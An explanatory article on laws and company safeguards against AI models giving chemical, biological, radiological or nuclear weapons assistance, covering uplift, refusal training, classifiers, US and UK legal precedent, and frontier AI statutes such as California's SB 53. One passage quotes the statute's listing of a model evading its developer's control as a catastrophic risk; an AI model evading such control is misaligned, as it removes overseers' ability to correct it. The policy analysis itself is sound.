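# Regulating AI Help with Weapons of Mass Destruction, and Why Few Oppose It

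## What does it mean to regulate AI help with weapons of mass destruction?

The regulation of AI help with weapons of mass destruction consists of the laws, bills and company rules intended to keep AI models from helping anyone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The models concerned are mostly general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can answer questions, write computer code and discuss science. A model that can help a chemistry student or a drug company can also produce some material useful to a poisoner, even though its developers did not design it for that. California addressed this risk in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US statute on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic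 Risk* (2025).

### The basic terms

CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the four types that laws usually list as weapons of mass destruction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines all four. Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals that injure through their effect on the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons harm through radiation or radioactive contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion as blast, heat and radiation.

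Most of the debate over AI and these weapons is about biology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two reasons in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). An infection can spread far beyond the people first attacked, and cheaper biotechnology has lowered some of the material barriers that used to keep amateurs out. Anthropic still places the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

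Weapons assistance is information or guidance from an AI model that helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. SB 53 uses the phrase "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of such a weapon (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The term does not cover explaining to a history class why states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, or telling a nurse what a radiation badge measures, because neither helps anyone make or release a weapon.

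Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other sources they could use. Suppose ten beginners with an internet connection each try to bake a loaf of bread, and four succeed. If seven out of ten similar beginners succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is three loaves in ten. If seven succeed in both groups, the uplift is zero, however good the model's advice was. The figure depends on who the bakers are (a professional might gain nothing) and on what resources the comparison group had. Researchers call such comparisons uplift studies. They can seldom test weapons work directly, because doing so might break national security law or a treaty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes the usual substitute, a harmless task of a similar kind, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk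 bacteria.

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model, but people measure capability in different ways. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defines frontier models by ability, as state-of-the-art models with advanced reasoning that can support many kinds of scientific and technical work. California's SB 53 defines them by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company can therefore tell whether the law covers a model before anyone has tested it. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and a developer who trains efficiently may produce a very capable model below the threshold. For this reason, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year.

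An open-weight model's developer has published its weights, the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and alter it. A hospital might run one to keep patient records inside its own building, and a university might adapt one to a language with few speakers. The developer no longer sees what users do with the model and cannot take it back.

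Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses in science or medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, 2026).

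### How a model differs from a library book

Much of the information an AI model can provide about weapons of mass destruction was published before the model existed, so it is fair to ask what a law about models could add.

An AI model can help people apply published information to their own problem. Suppose a beginner's loaf of bread comes out flat. A book on bread lists a dozen possible causes, and the reader must work out which applies. An internet search adds fifty more pages, some of them wrong and several contradicting one another. A model can take a photograph of the loaf and a description of the kitchen, pick out the most likely cause, rewrite the recipe for that oven, and respond again when the second loaf fails in a new way. Anthropic similarly says that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process, whereas a sufficiently advanced model can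 sort reliable information from unreliable and supply some of the tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, that people rarely write down.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, contrasts typing one question and getting all the information synthesised with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can now give tailored advice by voice and video while the user works.

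None of this gives anyone equipment, controlled materials or hands-on laboratory skill. Some experts think the lack of these still defeats most novices, and controlled studies of uplift have found anything from no measurable effect to a substantial one. The comparison with the library also leaves lawmakers with a drafting problem, because every fact in a model's answer may be public while the answer itself, chosen and arranged for one person's difficulty, exists nowhere else. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source, so the scope of the exclusion depends heavily on how "form" is interpreted.

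### Five places where a rule can act

A rule to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction with AI help can apply to the person who asks for help, the AI's answer, the developer's safeguards, the release of the model, or the physical materials for the weapon.

The most familiar rules apply to the person seeking help. A legislature can make it a crime to seek help with a weapon in order to kill, an offence that depends on intent, whatever the source of the help. It can also require a company to identify its users before giving them access to certain subjects. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose such a requirement for biological AI tools, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. They argue that checking the user is sounder than checking the content because nobody can yet reliably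 predict what a biological design will do from the design alone.

A rule on the answer forbids certain content no matter who the user is. The simplest version would make a company liable whenever its model gave instructions of a kind the rule describes. The description has to be exact enough for a court to apply. It also needs some version of the public-availability exception, which exempts information a person could already get in similar form without the model. Otherwise, a company could be liable because its chatbot repeated a school textbook. Because it restricts words, this kind of rule is also the most likely to raise questions under free speech law.

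Lawmakers can regulate a developer's safeguards instead of judging individual AI answers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute uses that term for a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from listed causes, including weapons assistance. Companies largely decide what their plans contain. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further, proposing that government define the safety outcomes and that licensed private auditors hold developers to them.

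A rule on release governs whether a model may be released, to whom, and in what form. It might require a test before launch, limit the model to approved customers, or bar publication of the weights. The United States has already used export controls in this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that an earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable to customers and returned to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. More often the developer decides alone. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, only to eligible institutions, under the terms in OpenAI's *Request access*. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to a model with unusual hacking ability, which gave defenders time to repair their systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls that an "ad hoc success", because it depended on one company's choice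 rather than a standing system. Release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot set conditions afterwards.

Physical materials come last in the chain, and rules on them need not mention AI. The main example is synthesis screening, which means checking synthetic DNA and RNA orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. According to Transformer, no US rule required anyone to do this screening in early 2026, though Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bipartisan bill to require it. The Belfer Center report also proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a register of owners. These measures work equally well against someone who learned everything from books. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of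 what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

Other writers divide the chain differently. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat biological data and specialised biological AI tools as separate targets for regulation, alongside general-purpose models and synthesis screening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filters that would keep weapons-relevant material out of models' training data. Few people in the field expect one checkpoint to be enough. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues for using several together, partly because anyone can download an open model and run it without company oversight.

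### What developers already do

The large developers now limit weapons assistance, mostly without being legally required to, and they start with a written ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its products to design, produce, acquire or deploy a CBRN weapon, and the company may warn users who break the policy, slow or suspend their access, or close their accounts.

As a second layer, developers reward the model during training for declining certain requests, so that it refuses them without any outside check. In April 2026, Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, a figure that *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites in a survey of company practice.

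Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen a conversation as it happens. According to Anthropic's account of its Fable 5 model, the company writes rules that separate permitted biology from protected biology, produces training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them. When the classifier detects a protected request, a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic first set the boundary so wide that it blocked almost all biology, then narrowed it in August 2026, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results or school biology, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

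Professional scientists routinely work on the blocked subjects, so developers have built vetted access for them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to state a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved users may do only the kinds of work described in the application. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use with safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations.

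Companies decide how much protection a model needs by testing it before launch. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each applied extra protections to a new model as a precaution. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that its models had reached the dangerous level, and Anthropic said it could not rule out that its own had. Their similar methods made a law easier to draft. A California State Senate press release described SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments".

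### An aim and a rule

Companies, legislators and biosecurity researchers all favour preventing weapons assistance, but people who share that aim can still oppose a particular bill because they disagree about at which of the five places to act, how strict the rule should be or who should pay for it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill on the same dangers. Some wanted more than SB 53 requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the same evidence on CBRN weapons that supporters of SB 53 cited, but concludes that "mere transparency is insufficient". The Belfer Center report warns that weak rules could permit a catastrophe and that clumsy ones could slow the medicine that would help to contain it.

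## How did the law treat weapons instructions before AI?

The best-known American case on whether the government may suppress instructions for a weapon began in February 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how the hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article, and the magazine said that everything in it was already public. Its editors wanted to show readers that official secrecy did not make the country safer. The department replied that a significant part of the text was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

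The government relied on an unusual rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing nuclear material and using it for energy, unless the government has declassified them. The data need not come from a government file, so a private citizen working from library books can produce restricted data. It is a crime to disclose such data with "reason to believe" that they will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The government may also ask a judge to stop the disclosure in advance.

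In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government had argued that even public facts can become dangerous once someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill a writer needs to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes heavy industry and a large team of scientists. But the article could be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, which researchers would now call uplift.

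Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom but could be reversed, while wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war. He acknowledged that he knew of no American court that had ever restrained a publication in this way. Before issuing the order, he offered both sides mediation.

No higher court ever ruled on his reasoning. While the case was on appeal, other newspapers published the secret information and the government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case in a one-word entry dated 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The case is therefore of limited use to later governments. It is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, under a statute that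 covers only nuclear matters, and the injunction kept the information secret for less than a year.

### The dispute over H5N1 research

The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. One arose in biology in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted studies to the journals *Science* and *Nature* on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread through the air between mammals. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

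The board could only make recommendations. Congress had never created a category of restricted data for biology, and a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 committed the government to keeping federally funded basic research open unless it was classified. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The two teams revised their papers, and in March the board changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government went further than the American one by making Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final manuscript to *Science*.

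The US government's more lasting response was to intervene earlier. A policy issued in March 2012 required federal agencies to review certain kinds of risky experiments they funded, so that they could deal with the danger before a scientist had anything to publish.

### Congress and the bomb manuals

The main federal law against giving weapons instructions, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, grew out of the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours, someone posted directions for a similar bomb online. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, proposed a ban on teaching people to make explosives for criminal purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) follows the proposal through three Congresses.

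| Date | Senate action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 1995 | Approved by unanimous voice vote | House and Senate negotiators replaced the ban with a study |
| 17 April 1996 | Voted 51–48 to set aside a motion to restore the ban | The terrorism bill went ahead without it |
| 28 June 1996 | Approved unanimously | Negotiators removed it from a defence bill |
| 19 June 1997 | Approved 94–0 | Negotiators removed it from the next defence bill |
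| 1 July 1999 | Passed with little comment | The House agreed in August and the president signed it |

The 1996 vote was close, unlike the others, and the debate in the Congressional Record (1996) explains why. Senator Joe Biden wanted to send the whole terrorism bill back to the negotiators with orders to restore the ban, and he dared his opponents to defend their votes against a television advert accusing them of protecting bomb-makers. Senator Orrin Hatch, who managed the bill, had some sympathy with the ban but thought the First Amendment worries about it were legitimate. He also warned that reopening negotiations would kill the bill. Every Democrat and one Republican, Arlen Specter, sided with Biden, and the other 51 Republicans present sided with Hatch.

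Fourteen months later the senators voted 94–0 for the ban itself, and the Congressional Record (1997) lists Hatch among those in favour. The 1996 vote had mostly measured how many senators would risk a larger bill for this provision. The ban did not become law through the 94–0 vote, but passed later as part of a bill for the relief of a single company, the Kerr-McGee Corporation.

Some people outside Congress did object, including Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor who had represented the government against *The Progressive* as a US attorney. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, he called a ban on internet postings futile, because a terrorist could read about explosives in a library with less risk of being traced. Another critic objected that the ban attacked speech instead of action and duplicated conspiracy law, the Reporters Committee for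 Freedom of the Press reported. Feinstein replied that an encyclopedia article differs from a set of instructions.

The study that Congress ordered in place of the ban addressed both objections. In April 1997 the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) confirmed that the material was easy to find. Its staff located at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts through a single website. The evidence that criminals relied on such texts was mostly circumstantial, since investigators had usually only found manuals among a suspect's belongings. In a clearer case, members of a Minnesota tax-protest group had learned how to make a toxin by reading a mail-order pamphlet.

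The department agreed with Feinstein that the ban would not duplicate existing law. Conspiracy law covered people who agreed with someone else to commit a crime, and the law on aiding and abetting covered people who deliberately helped with a crime that then took place. But someone who gave out instructions in the hope of helping a bomber had usually committed no federal offence if there was no agreement and no bombing took place. The department also suggested extending the ban to cover weapons of mass destruction as well as explosives, and Congress did so.

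### Intent and knowledge

Section 842(p) covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. It applies when the speaker either intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, "any person" in the statute includes companies as well as individuals.

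Lawyers call requirements of this kind mental-state tests, and the Justice Department had deliberately made them narrow. In its analysis, intent has to mean a conscious purpose. An encyclopedia publisher or a firm that trains quarry workers can foresee that some unknown person will misuse what it teaches about explosives, but in the department's view the First Amendment does not allow the government to punish either for that. The department noted that courts had consistently protected publishers even when a reader's dangerous conduct was foreseeable.

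Feinstein's first draft covered speakers who knew the information would be used in a crime. Courts usually take knowledge of a future event to mean practical certainty, which a prosecutor could seldom prove about a stranger's plans. The department therefore tied the knowledge requirement to what the recipient intends now. It thought a prosecutor would then need to show only that the speaker was aware of a high probability that the recipient had a criminal purpose. Under this test, a bookseller may stock a manual but may not sell it to a customer who has just said he wants it for an attack.

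The department also considered a looser test, requiring only "reasonable cause to believe" that a particular recipient would commit a crime. It thought a court would be more likely to strike this down, because a publisher who knew of some suspicious readers might stop publishing altogether, and everyone else would lose the information too. An older law against teaching the use of weapons for a civil disorder, as written, covered a teacher who merely had reason to know what the pupils would do. But a federal appeals court had already read that law to require intent or knowledge, in *United States v. Featherston* (1972).

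Section 842(p) needs no exception for publicly available information, because guilt depends on the speaker's state of mind. The department gave the example of a bank's blueprints. An architecture professor may show them to a class, but someone who gives the same blueprints to robbers to help them is guilty once the robbery takes place, even if the blueprints came from a textbook. A ban on publishing the blueprints to everyone would be much harder to defend, since the robbers could find them elsewhere.

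### A manual for murder

The hardest case for the intent test is a publisher who wants to help criminals but does not know who they are. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* concerned a mail-order book on contract killing. James Perry bought it, followed several of its instructions, and killed three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

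Paladin's only contact with Perry had been selling him books, and it did not know that he was planning anything. But to get an early ruling on the free-speech question, it accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and had known that they would. It added that it also sold to crime writers, police officers and people who enjoyed reading about crime.

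The trial court ruled for Paladin in 1996. The Justice Department thought this was a mistake, because the judge had treated the publisher's intent as irrelevant. In November 1997 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed and held that, on the agreed facts, the First Amendment did not protect the book. Paladin settled with the families in 1999 and withdrew the book.

Claimants can seldom count on a concession like Paladin's. As the Justice Department pointed out, most publishers of such material will argue that they mean well, and a prosecutor then has to prove a criminal purpose from the text or its marketing. *Rice* shows that a court can hold someone responsible for instructions sold to strangers, but it does not make the purpose easier to prove.

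### How often prosecutors have used the ban

Prosecutors seem to have used section 842(p) rarely. TRAC, a research group that collects federal court data, lists 12 convictions under all of section 842 in fiscal year 2026 (*18 USC Sec. 842*). Most of that section covers other offenses, such as unlicensed trade in explosives, so probably fewer than 12 of those convictions were for giving instructions.

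The known cases depended on what the defendant said and to whom. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website that carried bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty and received a one-year sentence in 2003. That same year, Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist, described an incendiary device to an audience in San Diego after someone asked him about it. His jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day. In 2020 a US soldier, Jarrett Smith, received 30 months for sharing explosives information online, including with an undercover FBI agent. Each defendant spoke or posted under his own name or account, and a court could examine his other statements for signs of what he wanted to happen.

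### The British approach

British law concentrates on the person who holds the information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors need not prove a terrorist purpose, but a defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research.

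In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the defendant must have known what kind of information the document contained. It also held that the offence does not cover things ordinary people use every day, such as street maps, even though a terrorist might want one. But the Lords otherwise applied the offence strictly. One defendant, a mentally ill prisoner, said he had collected the material to provoke his guards, and they held that this was no reasonable excuse. He would have committed no crime under section 842(p), because he had not taught anybody anything.

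Someone in Britain who saves a chatbot's instructions for a weapon has made a record of information, much as if they had copied them from a manual. Section 58 can apply to that person whatever the chatbot's developer intended or knew. But it can apply only after the chatbot has given the instructions, and it doesn't require the developer to prevent the chatbot from giving such instructions again.

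### Why an AI model fits the American test poorly

Suppose a stranger in the United States asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon and receives it. To use section 842(p), a prosecutor needs a defendant with the required state of mind. The only candidate is the developer, because the model is not a "person" under the statute, and the user asked for instructions, while the statute punishes only those who give them.

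A developer that forbids weapons work and trains its model to refuse such requests plainly does not intend to help. A company that advertised an unrestricted model to would-be poisoners would be closer to Paladin's position. The knowledge test would require the company to know that a particular user had a violent plan, and no employee reads most conversations. A developer with many millions of users may be nearly certain that a few of them mean harm, but it does not know which ones. Under the Justice Department's reasoning, it is therefore in the same position as the encyclopedia publisher.

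The user might even announce the plan in the chat. A bookseller who heard it would then know about the plan, but Congress had no reason in 1999 to consider whether a company knows something that only its software has received. The case against the company would be stronger if an automated filter had flagged the conversation and an employee had read it and let the user continue. This could discourage companies from monitoring users, since a company that monitors closely is more likely to acquire guilty knowledge than one that never looks. The developer of an open-weight model could hardly acquire such knowledge.

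Congress could loosen the test, perhaps by borrowing the "reason to believe" standard from the Atomic Energy Act. It would then face the Justice Department's 1997 objection that people would stop providing lawful information because a few recipients might misuse it. It would also face the newer dispute over whether a model's output counts as protected speech. Recent laws on frontier models mostly avoid the problem by regulating what the developer does before anyone asks the model a question. A company can break a duty to publish or follow a safety plan without knowing anything about a particular user.

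## What do frontier AI laws say about weapons assistance?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and all three describe weapons assistance in the same words. The wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

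New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) originally used different wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and a bill amending it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The original targeted "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes that included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. It also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed the deployment ban and replaced the definition with California's, including its exceptions. The new casualty threshold is about half the old one, so the definition now covers smaller attacks.

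Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its weapons clause matches California's word for word. A developer can therefore use one definition in all three states, though a court in one state would not have to follow another's interpretation.

### Other ways to word the clause

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties" if a model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The bill gave no casualty figure for such weapons. It also did not require the help to be expert-level, so simple advice could count if it made enough difference.

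The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, keeps California's figures for deaths and damage but changes the description of the help. The July 2026 text covers "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a weapon, and it adds cyber weapons to the usual four types. It drops the words "expert-level", so a model's advice could count even if any competent student could have given it, as long as the public could not get it elsewhere. "Development" may also cover earlier stages than California's word, "creation".

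The equivalent European wording appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must assess four listed risks, including the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. That risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do. This is close to a legal definition of uplift, because judging whether a model has lowered a barrier requires knowing how high it was before.

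| Text | Status | Help or harm covered | Size of the harm | Information available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon that the model caused or materially enabled | Mass casualties | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, Illinois law | Enacted | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Excluded if public in "a substantially similar form" |
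| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bill | Assistance "not publicly available" in development or release | Same as SB 53 | Excluded by the clause itself and again by SB 53's exception |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Enabling attacks or accidents | No figure | No separate exception |

### What each part of the clause covers

The California Legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers normally call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. Because the definition concerns a risk, it applies before anyone has been hurt. It also covers models that the company never releases, because the risk can arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". For example, thieves might copy an unreleased model from the company's servers, or an employee might misuse it.

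The words "materially contribute" mean that the model's part has to matter, but the model need not be the only cause. Someone making a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may have human helpers. SB 53 separately excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion would presumably apply if a frontier model had only translated the menus of a laboratory program that somebody later misused.

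"Expert-level" is the hardest term in the clause, and SB 53 does not define it either. It could mean advice as good as a specialist would give, or advice that lets a beginner perform like a specialist. A model might give a beginner patient, elementary advice that any second-year student could offer, and the beginner might succeed where he would otherwise have failed. The uplift would be large, but the advice would not be expert-level in the ordinary sense. Which reading a developer chooses affects how it tests a model. It can measure the quality of the advice by comparing the model's exam answers with those of specialists, or measure what the advice does for beginners by running a trial with them.

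The thresholds for deaths and damage exclude many terrible crimes. A poisoning that killed 12 people and seriously injured 30 would not meet them unless it also caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage threshold matters most for weapons such as radiological ones, which might injure few people but make a business district unusable. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

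The phrase "single incident" is ambiguous when there are several attacks. If one person uses a model's help to carry out ten attacks with ten casualties each, there are a hundred casualties in total, but no one attack reaches the threshold. The state could argue that the incident was the model's assistance, since the clause refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. The developer could answer that each attack was a separate incident. The dispute would matter mainly after an attack, when the company had to decide whether it was required to report to the state. Before an attack, the company only has to consider whether help of this kind could foreseeably contribute to a large one.

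### One user, three answers

Suppose someone with no scientific training is trying to make a chemical weapon and is stuck on one step. He hides his purpose and asks a frontier model three questions. Assume a successful attack would injure more than 50 people.

He first asks about a general property of a common class of substances, and the model gives him a fact from standard undergraduate textbooks. The public-availability exception applies, even though the model used its own words. It excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" outside the output of a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model. The fact would probably fail the expert-level test anyway.

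He then asks for an overview of the step. The model draws on 30 public papers and manuals, leaves out what is irrelevant or wrong, and arranges the rest on one page. Each fact is public, but nobody has published them together in this form. A specialist could have written the page in a few days.

Finally, he describes his equipment and what went wrong. The model works out the most likely cause and suggests a change. A specialist watching him work would have done much the same, and no published source covers this failure with his equipment.

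| Answer | Expert-level? | Already public in substantially similar form? | Could it form part of a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook fact | No | Yes | No |
| Summary of scattered sources | Probably | Open to argument | Open to argument |
| Tailored troubleshooting | Yes, if it took a specialist's judgement | Probably not | Probably |

### Where "substantially similar form" becomes hard to apply

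In a dispute over the summary, the state would have a better textual argument than the developer. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the legislature had no reason to add the words about form if only the facts mattered. "Form" therefore has to include at least some of the work of selecting and arranging the information. The developer would argue from the word "information" that everything on the page was public and the model only saved the user some research time.

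SB 53 gives no measure for deciding how closely the model's page must match published work to count as similar. If a published review article covers 28 of the 30 sources, the page is plainly similar to it. If one article covers half of them and a second covers the rest, the user would have had to find both and reconcile them. If there is no review, he would have had to do all the work himself. Judge Warren faced a related problem over the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979, but he could point to concepts that he had not found in public sources. A court judging a summary of entirely public papers could consider only how the summary arranged them.

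The troubleshooting answer looks like an easier case, but even there the developer has an argument. Suppose a manual lists a dozen reasons why the step can fail, and the model's diagnosis is one of them. That fact is public and the manual is easy to buy, but the model added the judgement that this cause, rather than the other eleven, explained the result. Whether the list and the diagnosis are "substantially similar" depends on whether a court compares their contents or their usefulness to the person who asked.

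SB 1047 made an exception for information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. A developer would have trouble using that exception to defend the summary of 30 technical papers, since an ordinary person could hardly have found and understood them. SB 53 doesn't refer to an ordinary person. A single paper in an obscure journal, which only a specialist would know to look for, can count as publicly accessible, and a model that repeats it may fall within the exception. SB 53 is therefore more generous to developers about obscure material and possibly stricter about material that a model has reorganised.

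Under SB 53's phrase "a source other than a foundation model," a developer cannot defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot, or a free open-weight model, gives the same answer. If it could, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. But users post chatbot answers on websites, which are not foundation models, and SB 53 does not settle whether those posts count as an independent source.

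The FRONTIER Act would add another difficulty because it contains both a limit on "assistance" and SB 53's exception for "information". Tailored help is almost by definition not publicly available, even when every fact in it is. A court would have to decide whether the information exception excludes help that the assistance clause would otherwise cover.

Despite these problems, the exception was a concession that helped SB 53 pass the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

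### What the state laws require of developers

In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company must plan for, assess and report. Illinois uses the definition in the same way. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act bans specific answers, so a developer does not break either law just because its model gives the troubleshooting advice in the example.

All three laws define two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications such as fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

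A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it handles catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it then applies
- its use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights against theft
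- risks from the company's own internal use of its models.

For weapons assistance, a company might describe the biology test it uses, the score that would cause concern, and the extra safeguards that score would trigger. The company chooses all three. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The company must review its framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

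Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Reports from smaller frontier developers need include little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part in the assessments. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. For example, a detailed account of how a model was tested for weapons risks could help an attacker. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

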